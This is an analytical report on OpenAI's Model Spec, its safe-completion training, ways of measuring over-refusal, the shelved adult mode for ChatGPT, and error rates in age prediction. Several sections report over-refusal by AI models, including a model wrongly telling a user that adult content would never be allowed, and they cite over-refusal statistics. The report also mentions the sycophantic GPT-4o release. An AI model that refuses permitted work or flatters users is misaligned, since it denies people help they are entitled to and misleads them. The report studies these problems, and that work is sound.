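The latest version of the Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's summary of the changelog, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), lists context, human oversight and side effects, among other topics, but does not mention erotica. OpenAI's note, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, says that the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults" without listing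 them. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the new text with the old and finds the red lines unchanged and the document similar in philosophy and practice. The rule on erotica has therefore probably survived in substance.

The new value of human agency favours a warning over a refusal when the main risk is to the user. The model should point out consequences that the user may have overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has made. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

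### Safe completions

The 2024 draft limited refusals to one sentence and prohibited preaching. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the recommended style to safe completion, in which the model helps as far as is safe instead of either fully complying or refusing. It had already trained GPT-5, released that August, to answer this way. Given the same request for pyrotechnic figures that o3 had accepted, GPT-5 declined to provide them, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

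In the first of two training stages, Yuan and colleagues add the relevant content policy to a request and have a reasoning model work out an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the request and train on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, so that the trained model learns to recall the policy by itself. It learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

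In the second stage the model writes its own replies and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full instructions for something dangerous score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. General guidance scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6, and training pushes the model towards it. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the same goal.

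OpenAI loosened the policy itself at the same time. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that too closely resembled them. Under the new policy, it should refuse if its reply would make harm materially easier. For instance, it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable method. If a user says he wants to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

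The invented filter example shows how safe completion differs from simply refusing less. The strict filter refuses 1,670 requests that the loose one answers, of which 1,520 are harmless and 150 harmful. Under safe completion, all 1,670 would get general guidance. Users with harmless requests would get part of what they wanted, and the others would get little they could use. If the model misjudged how much detail to give in a tenth of the 150 harmful cases, it would give 15 harmful answers, compared with 150 under the loose filter.

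Developers can also change the reply without changing which requests the assistant refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives, aims to preserve the refusal boundary while making replies to refused requests more explanatory. Before GPT-5's release, Anthropic reported that it had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer replies that complied with policy and were more helpful. Yuan and colleagues point out, however, that Anthropic did not combine the scores for compliance and helpfulness into one explicit reward.

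Safe completion is less useful to someone who wants erotica. A chemistry student may be satisfied with the principle behind a reaction, but a user who asks for an explicit scene and gets one that stops before the sex doesn't get most of what he wanted.

### How well the method worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, products that also differ in many other ways. The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four replies to each prompt from every model, and had a reasoning model grade the replies.

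In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies safer on "dual-use" requests, which might be innocent or harmful, and left safety about the same on the rest. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points in safety on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of them could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

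Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the reply was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The human results are more convincing than the automatic ones. The automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and its scale assigned 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety advice and 3 to concrete alternatives. On malicious requests, safe completion gained more than a point in the controlled pair, but some of that gain follows directly from the scale. The human reviewers chose the reply they found more useful. They also judged safety for themselves, so the looser policy could not raise the score just by redefining what counts as safe.

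OpenAI's researchers were nonetheless testing their own company's method. They found one regression, on malicious requests about illicit acts, where the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than its counterpart. They think the additional failures were probably minor.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

None of those scores measures how often a model wrongly refuses a request. To measure that, researchers need requests that look dangerous but aren't. Paul Röttger and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, used language models to generate about 80,000 safe prompts that look dangerous.

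Each test yields two rates, the share of safe prompts that the model refuses and the share of unsafe prompts that it answers. In the filter example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one lowers the first rate from 20% to 4% and raises the second from 10% to 40%. A developer that reports only the drop in refusals leaves out the increase in unsafe prompts answered. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tests use prompts chosen to be confusing.

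Safe completions make refusals harder to count. GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics began with "Sorry" but went on to give several paragraphs of suggestions, so a grader could call it a refusal or an answer. If graders count such replies as answers, the refusal rate falls even when users get no more of what they asked for. Policy changes also affect which refusals count as over-refusals. Refusing to write an explicit scene follows the rules while they forbid it, but becomes an over-refusal once the developer permits erotica.

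Companies often claim to have reduced wrong refusals without publishing the rates. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, had fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Neither the announcement nor the company's other release notes from 2026 give a rate of wrong refusals. The announcement's wording would fit a fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%.

### Whether the aim is to serve users or to keep them

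Over-refusal is a defect, and users complain about it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user reported asking ChatGPT about the adult content planned for December 2025 and being told that it would never allow such content again. A model is an unreliable source on its maker's plans, but a customer who gets that reply after reading the opposite from Sam Altman has good reason to complain.

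Reducing unnecessary refusals also helps keep customers, and it can please politicians. Kowatek reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, thought the February 2025 changes might have been partly an attempt to impress the new Trump administration. Trump had attacked technology companies for moderating content in ways he thought shut out conservatives.

All these motives lead a company to refuse fewer harmless requests. They lead to different choices when fewer refusals also mean more harmful answers. A company mainly concerned with correcting wrong refusals would publish the rates of both wrong refusals and harmful answers, and would fix wrong refusals as readily on topics that bring in no money as on those that do. It would also withdraw a popular update if harmful answers increased. Internal launch criteria would be the best evidence of a company's motive, particularly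 if they showed how much extra harm it would accept for a given gain in use.

In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because its usage figures were good, despite testers' doubts. But on June 6, 2025, it withdrew an o4-mini update meant to improve the length of replies, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI said it did so because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The withdrawal would be stronger evidence that the company puts content concerns ahead of popularity if it had said whether users liked the update.

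The timing is weak evidence against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI was already asking for short refusals without preaching in May 2024, and it released GPT-5 with safe completions two months before Turley's "Code Orange" over competition. But the company had been tracking how often people returned since 2023, so commercial interest may have played a part all along. Still, in March 2026 it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's replies. A company interested only in longer conversations would have had reason to keep them.

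### Whether harm rose

The controlled comparison is the best available evidence, and it suggests that a developer can make a model more helpful without making it less safe overall. However, it supports using safe completions, not raising the threshold for refusal. The o4-mini episode shows that even a change aimed at reply length can increase the amount of flagged content, though OpenAI did not say by how much. For the February 2025 revision, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec better than in the previous May, and attributed most of the improvement to training instead of the new rules. That result measures only how closely models follow the Spec, and a model could follow a looser Spec perfectly while doing more harm.

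All these figures concern what a model writes. A content flag records a suspected policy breach, and a grader estimates how much damage an answer might do, but neither shows whether anyone was hurt as a result.

Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking was stricter about erotica than o3 and followed OpenAI's policy on it more closely. The improvement was especially clear on requests that the graders classed as malicious. Two months after releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it would soon allow erotica for adults.

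## OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations, and why it was shelved

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He said that in December, once the company had extended its age checks, it would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults", as Butts reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift*. Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT strict out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for the many users who had no such problems, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*.

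Earlier that month, OpenAI had already told outside developers that it would support "mature (18+) experiences" once it had suitable age verification, according to Tangermann (2025) in *Two Months Ago, Sam Altman Was Boasting That OpenAI Didn’t Have to*. But the post seems to have surprised the company. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said that Altman had not planned the remark and that it caught OpenAI's press team off guard. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had given employees no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

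The timing annoyed staff, because OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours earlier. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) reported that none of the council's eight members specialized in suicide prevention. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described the members' role as advisory and added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council could object to adult mode but not stop it.

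The next day, in a post that TechSpot reproduced, Altman wrote that he had meant erotica as "just one example" of more freedom for adults. Fortune (2025) reported that he said OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

His first post also claimed that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, but the evidence for this is limited. On October 27, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%, which would leave 20 to 35 of every 100. The figures also come from a product that still excluded erotica, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat a lonely user after weeks of sexual role-play.

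OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again and set no new date. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

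At the beginning of March, OpenAI was still discussing when to launch adult mode. On March 26 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that it was on hold with no release date. According to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback*, the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any product decision.

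### What adult mode would have allowed

The Wall Street Journal's March 2026 article, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, gives the fullest description of the design. Adults who opted in could have had erotic conversations in text, but ChatGPT would not have produced erotic images, voice or video. Scenes involving children or a lack of consent would have stayed forbidden. Babel's *OpenAI відклала випуск «дорослого режиму» для ChatGPT* reports that code in ChatGPT's web app called the project "Citron mode" and suggested that users might have to confirm they were over 18.

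An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the result would be smut, not pornography. OpenAI published no rule separating the two, and Altman had left open how far "erotica" should go, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. A user who asked for the night scene described earlier would presumably have got more than the current rules allow, but nobody outside the company knows how much more.

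Limiting erotic conversations to text would have kept ChatGPT out of the trouble Grok got into over undressed pictures of real people. It would have done much less to prevent emotional attachment, since people can grow attached to a chatbot through text alone. It also would not have protected teenagers whom the system mistook for adults.

OpenAI had other measures for the risk of attachment. The spokeswoman said that it trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and to remind them that they need real-world relationships. The company had also prepared a plan to monitor adult mode's long-term effects, good and bad, after launch. When it put the project on hold, it decided to measure those effects before launching.

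### Why a partial permission is harder to build than a ban

OpenAI had run into the problem before ChatGPT existed. In early 2021, executives noticed that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the company's models, was unsuitable for a workplace. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the game sometimes introduced violent sexual exploitation unprompted, or responded to a tame sexual theme with far more intense content. On OpenAI's own interface for developers, when a user described a man and his daughter entering a room, the model too often responded with a scene of incest.

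OpenAI removed AI Dungeon from its platform and banned erotica later that year. Its moderation tools were not precise enough to separate mainstream erotica from the material the company wanted to exclude. Some employees also feared that erotica would crowd out every other use. "We didn't want to be just an erotica company," one of them recalled.

Engineers had much the same difficulty with adult mode. Models that OpenAI had trained to avoid sexual content did not produce it reliably. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when the engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Business Today reports that the difficulty was in removing such material from the training data. Both accounts could be right, because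 a model can learn whatever the engineers fail to remove, and its output then has to be filtered.

Better data alone may not solve this. Permitted and forbidden sexual stories share much of their vocabulary and many of their plots. Because a model learns which words and events tend to follow one another, training it to write the permitted kind can also make it more likely to write the forbidden kind. The developer can add examples of the model declining to write forbidden stories, but those examples have to cover many themes and many ways of hinting at them.

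To enforce a ban, a model or filter only has to distinguish explicit sex from everything else. If it blocks too much, a user loses a love scene that the rules allowed, which is annoying but harmless. Allowing some explicit content also requires judging age, consent and kinship, and the relevant facts may be far from the explicit passage.

Suppose a user mentions in his third message that a character is in her last year of school, then asks for a sex scene in his fortieth. If all erotica is banned, a filter can block the request by reading the fortieth message alone. If some is allowed, the filter has to connect that message with the third and determine whether the character is 17 or a 22-year-old university student. The user may also change her age in between to test the filter.

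To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users ask for a million explicit scenes, of which 10,000 contain something forbidden. If all explicit scenes are banned, a filter that recognises 99% of them lets through 100 of the forbidden ones. If OpenAI allows the rest, the filter has to distinguish forbidden scenes from other explicit ones. If it catches 95% of the forbidden scenes, it lets through 500. If it also mistakes 5% of the permitted scenes for forbidden ones, it blocks 49,500 scenes that adults were allowed to read. Those make up 84% of everything it blocks, so users would often complain about over-refusal in a product that OpenAI had promoted as offering them freedom.

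The number of requests would probably rise too, because more people ask for erotica when they expect to get it. If requests tripled and the proportions stayed the same, 1,500 forbidden scenes would get through.

The Model Spec's section on emotional reliance would still have applied in adult mode, but it would have been hard to apply to role-play, because "I can't live without you" is an ordinary line in a love story. A model playing the user's lover would have to judge whether the user took such lines as fiction, and might need to revise that judgment over months of conversation. A filter for illegal scenes would not address this difficulty.

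None of this makes a partial permission impossible, and companion apps have offered erotic chat for years. The Next Web's conclusion that the feature was "resistant to being built safely" goes further than the evidence. According to Babel, two people told the Financial Times about the training difficulties, but neither account includes a failure rate. OpenAI may have been able to build adult mode but not to the standard it wanted, or not at a cost it was willing to pay.

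### What the advisers and staff objected to

The council's members had already expressed strong reservations. When they met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026, they learned that the company was going ahead anyway. People familiar with the meeting told the Journal that the members were unanimous and furious. The members warned that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but the Journal's article doesn't mention one.

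In response to concerns about minors, OpenAI said its age prediction performed about as well as the rest of the industry's but would never be completely foolproof. At one point, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The company and its council therefore agreed that some minors would gain access to erotic conversations, but disagreed about whether that was acceptable.

On dependence, OpenAI pointed to its training against exclusive relationships and its monitoring plan. Neither side had direct evidence about erotic use of ChatGPT, since ChatGPT did not allow it. The council reasoned from deaths that followed other kinds of attachment, and it was reasonable to fear that erotic conversations would strengthen users' attachment. Monitoring might have shown whether they did, but only after people had been exposed to the risk.

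Staff had compiled a similar list, according to documents the Journal reviewed: compulsive use, overreliance on the chatbot, a drive towards more extreme or taboo content, and the crowding out of offline social and romantic relationships. The drive towards extremes would also have made the engineering problem worse, because users who tire of ordinary scenes and want something stronger will test the boundary more often, giving the filter more chances to fail.

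Some employees doubted that the product belonged in a company whose stated mission is to make AI benefit humanity. A former senior employee, who left partly because of the issue, told the Financial Times that people need other people and that a chatbot should not replace friends or relatives, according to Business Today.

Other people at OpenAI supported looser rules on principle. Officials told the Journal that they didn't feel comfortable banning sexual content for adults, and some staff worried that the reasoning behind the ban resembled earlier arguments for suppressing LGBT content. In 2024, at least a year before Altman wrote his post, a group of employees and executives had suggested several porn-related products. Colleagues replied that OpenAI was already struggling to handle existing uses safely, particularly when it came to users' mental health, and the ideas were dropped.

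### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, told colleagues that adult mode would harm users and complained that the company's protections for children were inadequate, according to Babel. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, The American Bazaar reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

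Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...", Landymore reported for Futurism. It also said she had made valuable contributions, according to TechSpot.

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI acted to remove a critic or to respond to a discrimination complaint. The timing is consistent with either explanation, and nobody has published the complaint or the findings of any investigation. Her departure did not end the opposition to adult mode. The council objected that same month, and OpenAI dropped the launch two months later.

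### What investors had to gain and lose

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to The Next Web. Altman had been more hopeful about the money. In August 2025 he said on a podcast that OpenAI had resisted products that could "juice growth or revenue" but conflicted with its long-term mission, such as a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. He evidently thought sexual products would sell, though his example was an avatar and not text erotica. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) also called the plan lucrative in *OpenAI's Porn Pivot Is Problematic*, pointing to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly visitors.

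Whether the upside was small depends on how many of those people would have paid. If one in a thousand had started a $20-a-month subscription because of adult mode, OpenAI would have gained $192 million a year before costs. That is less than half of the $500 million or more that SpaceX set aside for litigation, at least partly over Grok's images. It is also tiny for a company valued at $730 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If one in a hundred had subscribed, the gain would have been $1.92 billion a year, and the investors might have reached a different conclusion.

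The available evidence favours the lower figure. Grok's companion characters attracted many more downloads than payments in their first days. Fortune also cites Civitai, an AI art platform that deliberately allowed mature content from its launch and struggled to make money from it. But Semafor's writer recalled an erotic chatbot service on which many users, perhaps most, were women, so more people may want text erotica than Grok's largely male audience suggests.

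Besides lawsuits, OpenAI risked putting off business customers and investors. It was courting companies and preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. It had just listed the suits over users' deaths among its main risks in a financial document for investors. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes the scandal over Grok's images undressing people as a further reason for investors to worry.

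### What OpenAI confirmed and what others reported

Several reports from March 26 don't separate what OpenAI said from what the Financial Times learned from its sources. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) can be read as saying OpenAI confirmed that concerns among investors and employees led to the decision. Business Today's more detailed account attributes only the hold and the planned research to OpenAI's spokesperson.

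| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Adult mode is on hold with no release date, and research comes first | OpenAI, to the Financial Times |
| Text with adult themes, "smut" rather than pornography | OpenAI, to The Wall Street Journal |
| Compulsive use, escalation and other risks | Internal documents seen by The Wall Street Journal |
| Unanimous council, "sexy suicide coach" | Unnamed people, to The Wall Street Journal |
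| Trouble with training and data | Two unnamed people, to the Financial Times |
| Investors' doubts | Two unnamed people, to the Financial Times |
| Internal discussion of scrapping the project altogether | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times |

The accounts based on unnamed sources are credible, since the two newspapers agree on the main concerns and OpenAI answered several of the Journal's points without denying them. They are weaker evidence of what finally led OpenAI to shelve the plan, because engineers, advisers and investors each saw part of the process and may overrate the part they saw.

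### Why OpenAI stopped in March

Safety concerns and technical problems explain the delays better than they explain the hold. OpenAI knew in January that its whole council opposed the plan, and it continued anyway. According to the Journal's sources, internal concerns and technical challenges were among the reasons for the postponement in early March, but OpenAI still said it would release adult mode eventually. If an unreliable filter had been the only problem, the company could have kept working on it.

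That month, as Thubron reports, OpenAI was turning towards tools for businesses and away from what it called "side quests". It planned a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT with its browser and its coding agent. On March 24 it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment. On March 26 OpenAI confirmed the hold on adult mode. Since it was prepared to give up Sora for the sake of focus, it probably needed little persuading to shelve a feature with a doubtful return.

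Focus can't be the whole explanation, though. Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Generating text takes much less, so shelving adult mode would mainly have saved staff time and trouble. OpenAI could also have repeated its early March statement that other work had a higher priority. Instead, it made any launch depend on research into emotional attachment, one of the council's two main concerns. By then the council's warnings had become public, and a launch would have looked worse than in January.

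The financial and safety explanations overlap. Investors objected that the revenue was too small for the risk, and much of that risk was that minors would get in and users would become dependent, leading to lawsuits and bad publicity. They were thus weighing harm to users as a cost to the company. If the expected revenue had been ten times larger, the same warnings might not have been enough to stop the plan.

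Most likely, the new strategy and investors' doubts determined when OpenAI stopped, and the warnings and technical problems had already made adult mode easy to give up. heise online, summarising the Financial Times, gives more weight to investors and internal resistance. OpenAI could strengthen the case that safety was the main reason by publishing what it is studying and what result would allow a launch.

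### No launch and no published research by December 2026

In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) described adult mode as postponed indefinitely but not cancelled, with ChatGPT's restrictions on explicit content still in place. As of December, there was no sign of a launch, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI had not published the promised research, a timetable for it or a description of its design.

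Nine months is too short to conclude that the company has abandoned the research, particularly since it promised a long-term study. Such a study is also hard to run. ChatGPT doesn't offer erotic conversations, so OpenAI would have to study users of other products or open adult mode to a limited number of volunteers. People who choose an erotic chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups could make loneliness look like an effect of use when it was a cause. A trial that gave adult mode to a random half of the volunteers would avoid that problem, but it would deliberately expose people to the risk that the council had warned about.

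The closest known work concerns relationship advice. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for advice on life, and nearly half of those are about relationships and dealings with other people, according to internal OpenAI documents that The New York Times described in November. OpenAI found that the replies sometimes intensified users' emotional reactions instead of helping them step back, according to The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*. This finding is relevant to a chatbot that would play the user's partner, but it doesn't measure the effects of erotic conversations.

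OpenAI also still lacks a dependable way to keep minors out. Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13 while using accounts registered to adults, and the accounts stayed in the adult version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

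## How age checks work and how often they fail

OpenAI had to tell adults from minors before it could offer erotica to adults only. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it announced that it would put the safety of teenagers ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict. It began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, while it was still preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI never released the adult content, but it kept the age check and now uses it to decide who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT.

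### From signals to a teen account

Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, when it is usually active, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation.

Anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 at sign-up is put in the teen version, so age prediction matters mainly for people who give an adult age. For example, a two-month-old account whose owner registered as 21 might be active from four in the afternoon, inactive during school hours, and full of questions about algebra. Like a refusal filter, an age-prediction model usually produces a score, and the company treats the user as a minor if the score reaches a threshold.

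OpenAI does not state in either document its threshold or how much each signal counts. It says it defaults to the safer experience when unsure of someone's age, which suggests a fairly low threshold.

If the score is high enough, the account stays open but moves to the teen version, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, handles verification for OpenAI and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections.

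Age predictions can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months. Verification removes that risk, because OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. But a child who uses a parent's verified account will therefore get the adult version indefinitely, even if the conversations sound like a child's.

### Prediction, face scans and identity documents

OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for any of the three methods, so a comparison has to start from how each one works.

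| | Age prediction | Live selfie | Identity document with selfie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of age | Habits and topics | How old a face looks | Date of birth |
| A likely mistake | A 17-year-old pupil and a 19-year-old student use ChatGPT alike | A 17-year-old looks 19 | An older brother takes the check with his own passport |
| What the user gives up | The company analyses conversations and hours of use | A photo of the face | A photo of the face, full name and date of birth |
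| Effort for the user | None | A camera | A camera and a valid document |

Checking an ID document should be the most accurate method, since the document states a date of birth and Persona compares its photo with the selfie. A face scan should work well for a child of 12 or a man of 50, but poorly for people close to 18, where the answer matters most. Age prediction has the same weakness near 18 and also needs time to collect signals.

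Verification and age prediction carry different privacy risks. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users may cover the number on their ID. The images are still at risk while they are stored, and a breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed ID images that users had submitted. Age prediction doesn't require these images, but the company has to examine the habits of all unverified users, including adults.

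Developers also worry that people will give up when asked to verify their age. Suppose 10% of adults abandon ChatGPT when asked for a selfie. If OpenAI asked everyone at sign-up, it would lose 10% of its new adult users. If it asked only the 5% of adults whom age prediction had mistaken for minors, it would lose at most 0.5%, because some who refused would stay in the teen version. That is a strong commercial reason to predict age first and verify it later. Biometric Update, a trade publication, points out that the appeal process for adults mistaken for minors is traditional age verification under a newer label.

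### The 12% figure

An age check can wrongly pass a minor as an adult or treat an adult as a minor. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a figure of about 12% from The Wall Street Journal for minors passed as adults.

If 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, the calculation is short:

100 million × 12% = 12 million minors passed as adults

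A base of 100 million users under 18 is plausible. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so 100 million would be about one in ten. In the organisation's 2026 survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT.

The rate is harder to apply because the result depends on which minors OpenAI tested. Suppose half of the 100 million gave their real age at sign-up. They are already in the teen version, so the system doesn't need to predict their age. If the 12% describes the other half, who registered as adults, the system treats 6 million of them as adults. If it describes all minors, the system treats 12 million as adults, all from the 50 million who registered that way, so it misses 24% of that group. The figure also dates from before late March 2026, and OpenAI says it has continued to refine the model.

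Some reports instead give an error rate of about 10%. This may be a later measurement, or it may count something else, such as the share of all users whom the system puts in the wrong age group. With a billion users, a 10% error would affect 100 million people. If 12 million of them were minors, the other 88 million would be adults whom OpenAI had treated as children, and both percentages could be correct.

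Under those assumptions, adult mode could have reached at most 12 million minors. It was to be opt-in, so minors who didn't try to switch it on would have seen no change. If one in ten had tried, that would be 1.2 million. If OpenAI had then required a selfie or document and this had stopped nine in ten of them, 120,000 would have got through.

The real number could be well above that, because teenagers who give a false age to escape restrictions are probably the most likely to look for an erotic setting. They also have the most practice at getting past a check. How much a further check would have helped also depends on what it required, which OpenAI never published.

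At present the error costs less than it would have under adult mode, because the rules for adults still exclude most explicit sex.

### What a stricter threshold does to adults

OpenAI could miss fewer minors by lowering the threshold, but it would then misjudge more adults. The table assumes a billion weekly users, 100 million of them under 18. The error rates are invented, except for the reported 12% in the middle row.

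| Score at which OpenAI treats the user as a minor | Minors passed as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults as a share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 million (20%) | 18 million (2%) | 18% |
| 0.5 | 12 million (12%) | 45 million (5%) | 34% |
| 0.3 | 5 million (5%) | 135 million (15%) | 59% |

Lowering the setting from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 7 million more minors and puts 90 million more adults in the teen version, or about 13 adults for each minor. The ratio is so high because adults outnumber minors nine to one. At the strictest setting, most people in the teen version would be adults.

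Whether it is acceptable to mistake an adult for a minor depends on what the adult loses. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may barely notice the teen version, while a novelist who can no longer write a love scene has to show her face or her passport to regain access. The error also costs OpenAI advertising revenue, because it shows no ads in accounts that it predicts belong to minors. This gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a higher threshold for classifying users as minors, even if it says it errs on the side of caution.

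More verification would reduce both errors at once, though at a price in privacy and lost users.

### ChatGPT for Teens

For accounts that the system judged to be under 18, the January rollout restricted graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content promoting extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, settings and filters within the ordinary app. Users get it automatically if they gave an age of 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

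The new rules cover how ChatGPT talks to teenagers as well as what it discusses with them. It should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model also shouldn't call itself a friend. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break, and they or their parents can set quiet hours. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in certain high-risk situations.

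### What Common Sense Media found

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17, 2026, and half between August 25 and September 28. To see what the launch had changed, it used the same prompts and the same kinds of account in both periods. Most of the accounts were registered to users aged 13 to 17. Child psychiatrists decided in advance which of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

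To check ChatGPT's age prediction, testers sent it 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, The Indian Express reports. They said they were 13 and mentioned middle school, puberty, homework and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but didn't move the accounts into the teen version or ask for proof of age.

The result doesn't show how often the age check fails to identify a minor. OpenAI classifies accounts, and the 982 prompts were sent from a limited number of them, so the sample is much smaller than 982. The testers were also adults imitating children, and their hours of use or the newness of their accounts may have suggested an adult user. OpenAI might have moved a real 13-year-old to the teen version after a month.

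Even so, the test exposes a serious weakness. A user's statement that he is 13 is about the best evidence of his age that a conversation can offer, and a week is long enough to have many sexual or romantic conversations. The outcome seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer experience when in doubt. A joking claim to be 13 shouldn't settle the matter, but OpenAI could at least ask for verification when an account keeps repeating it.

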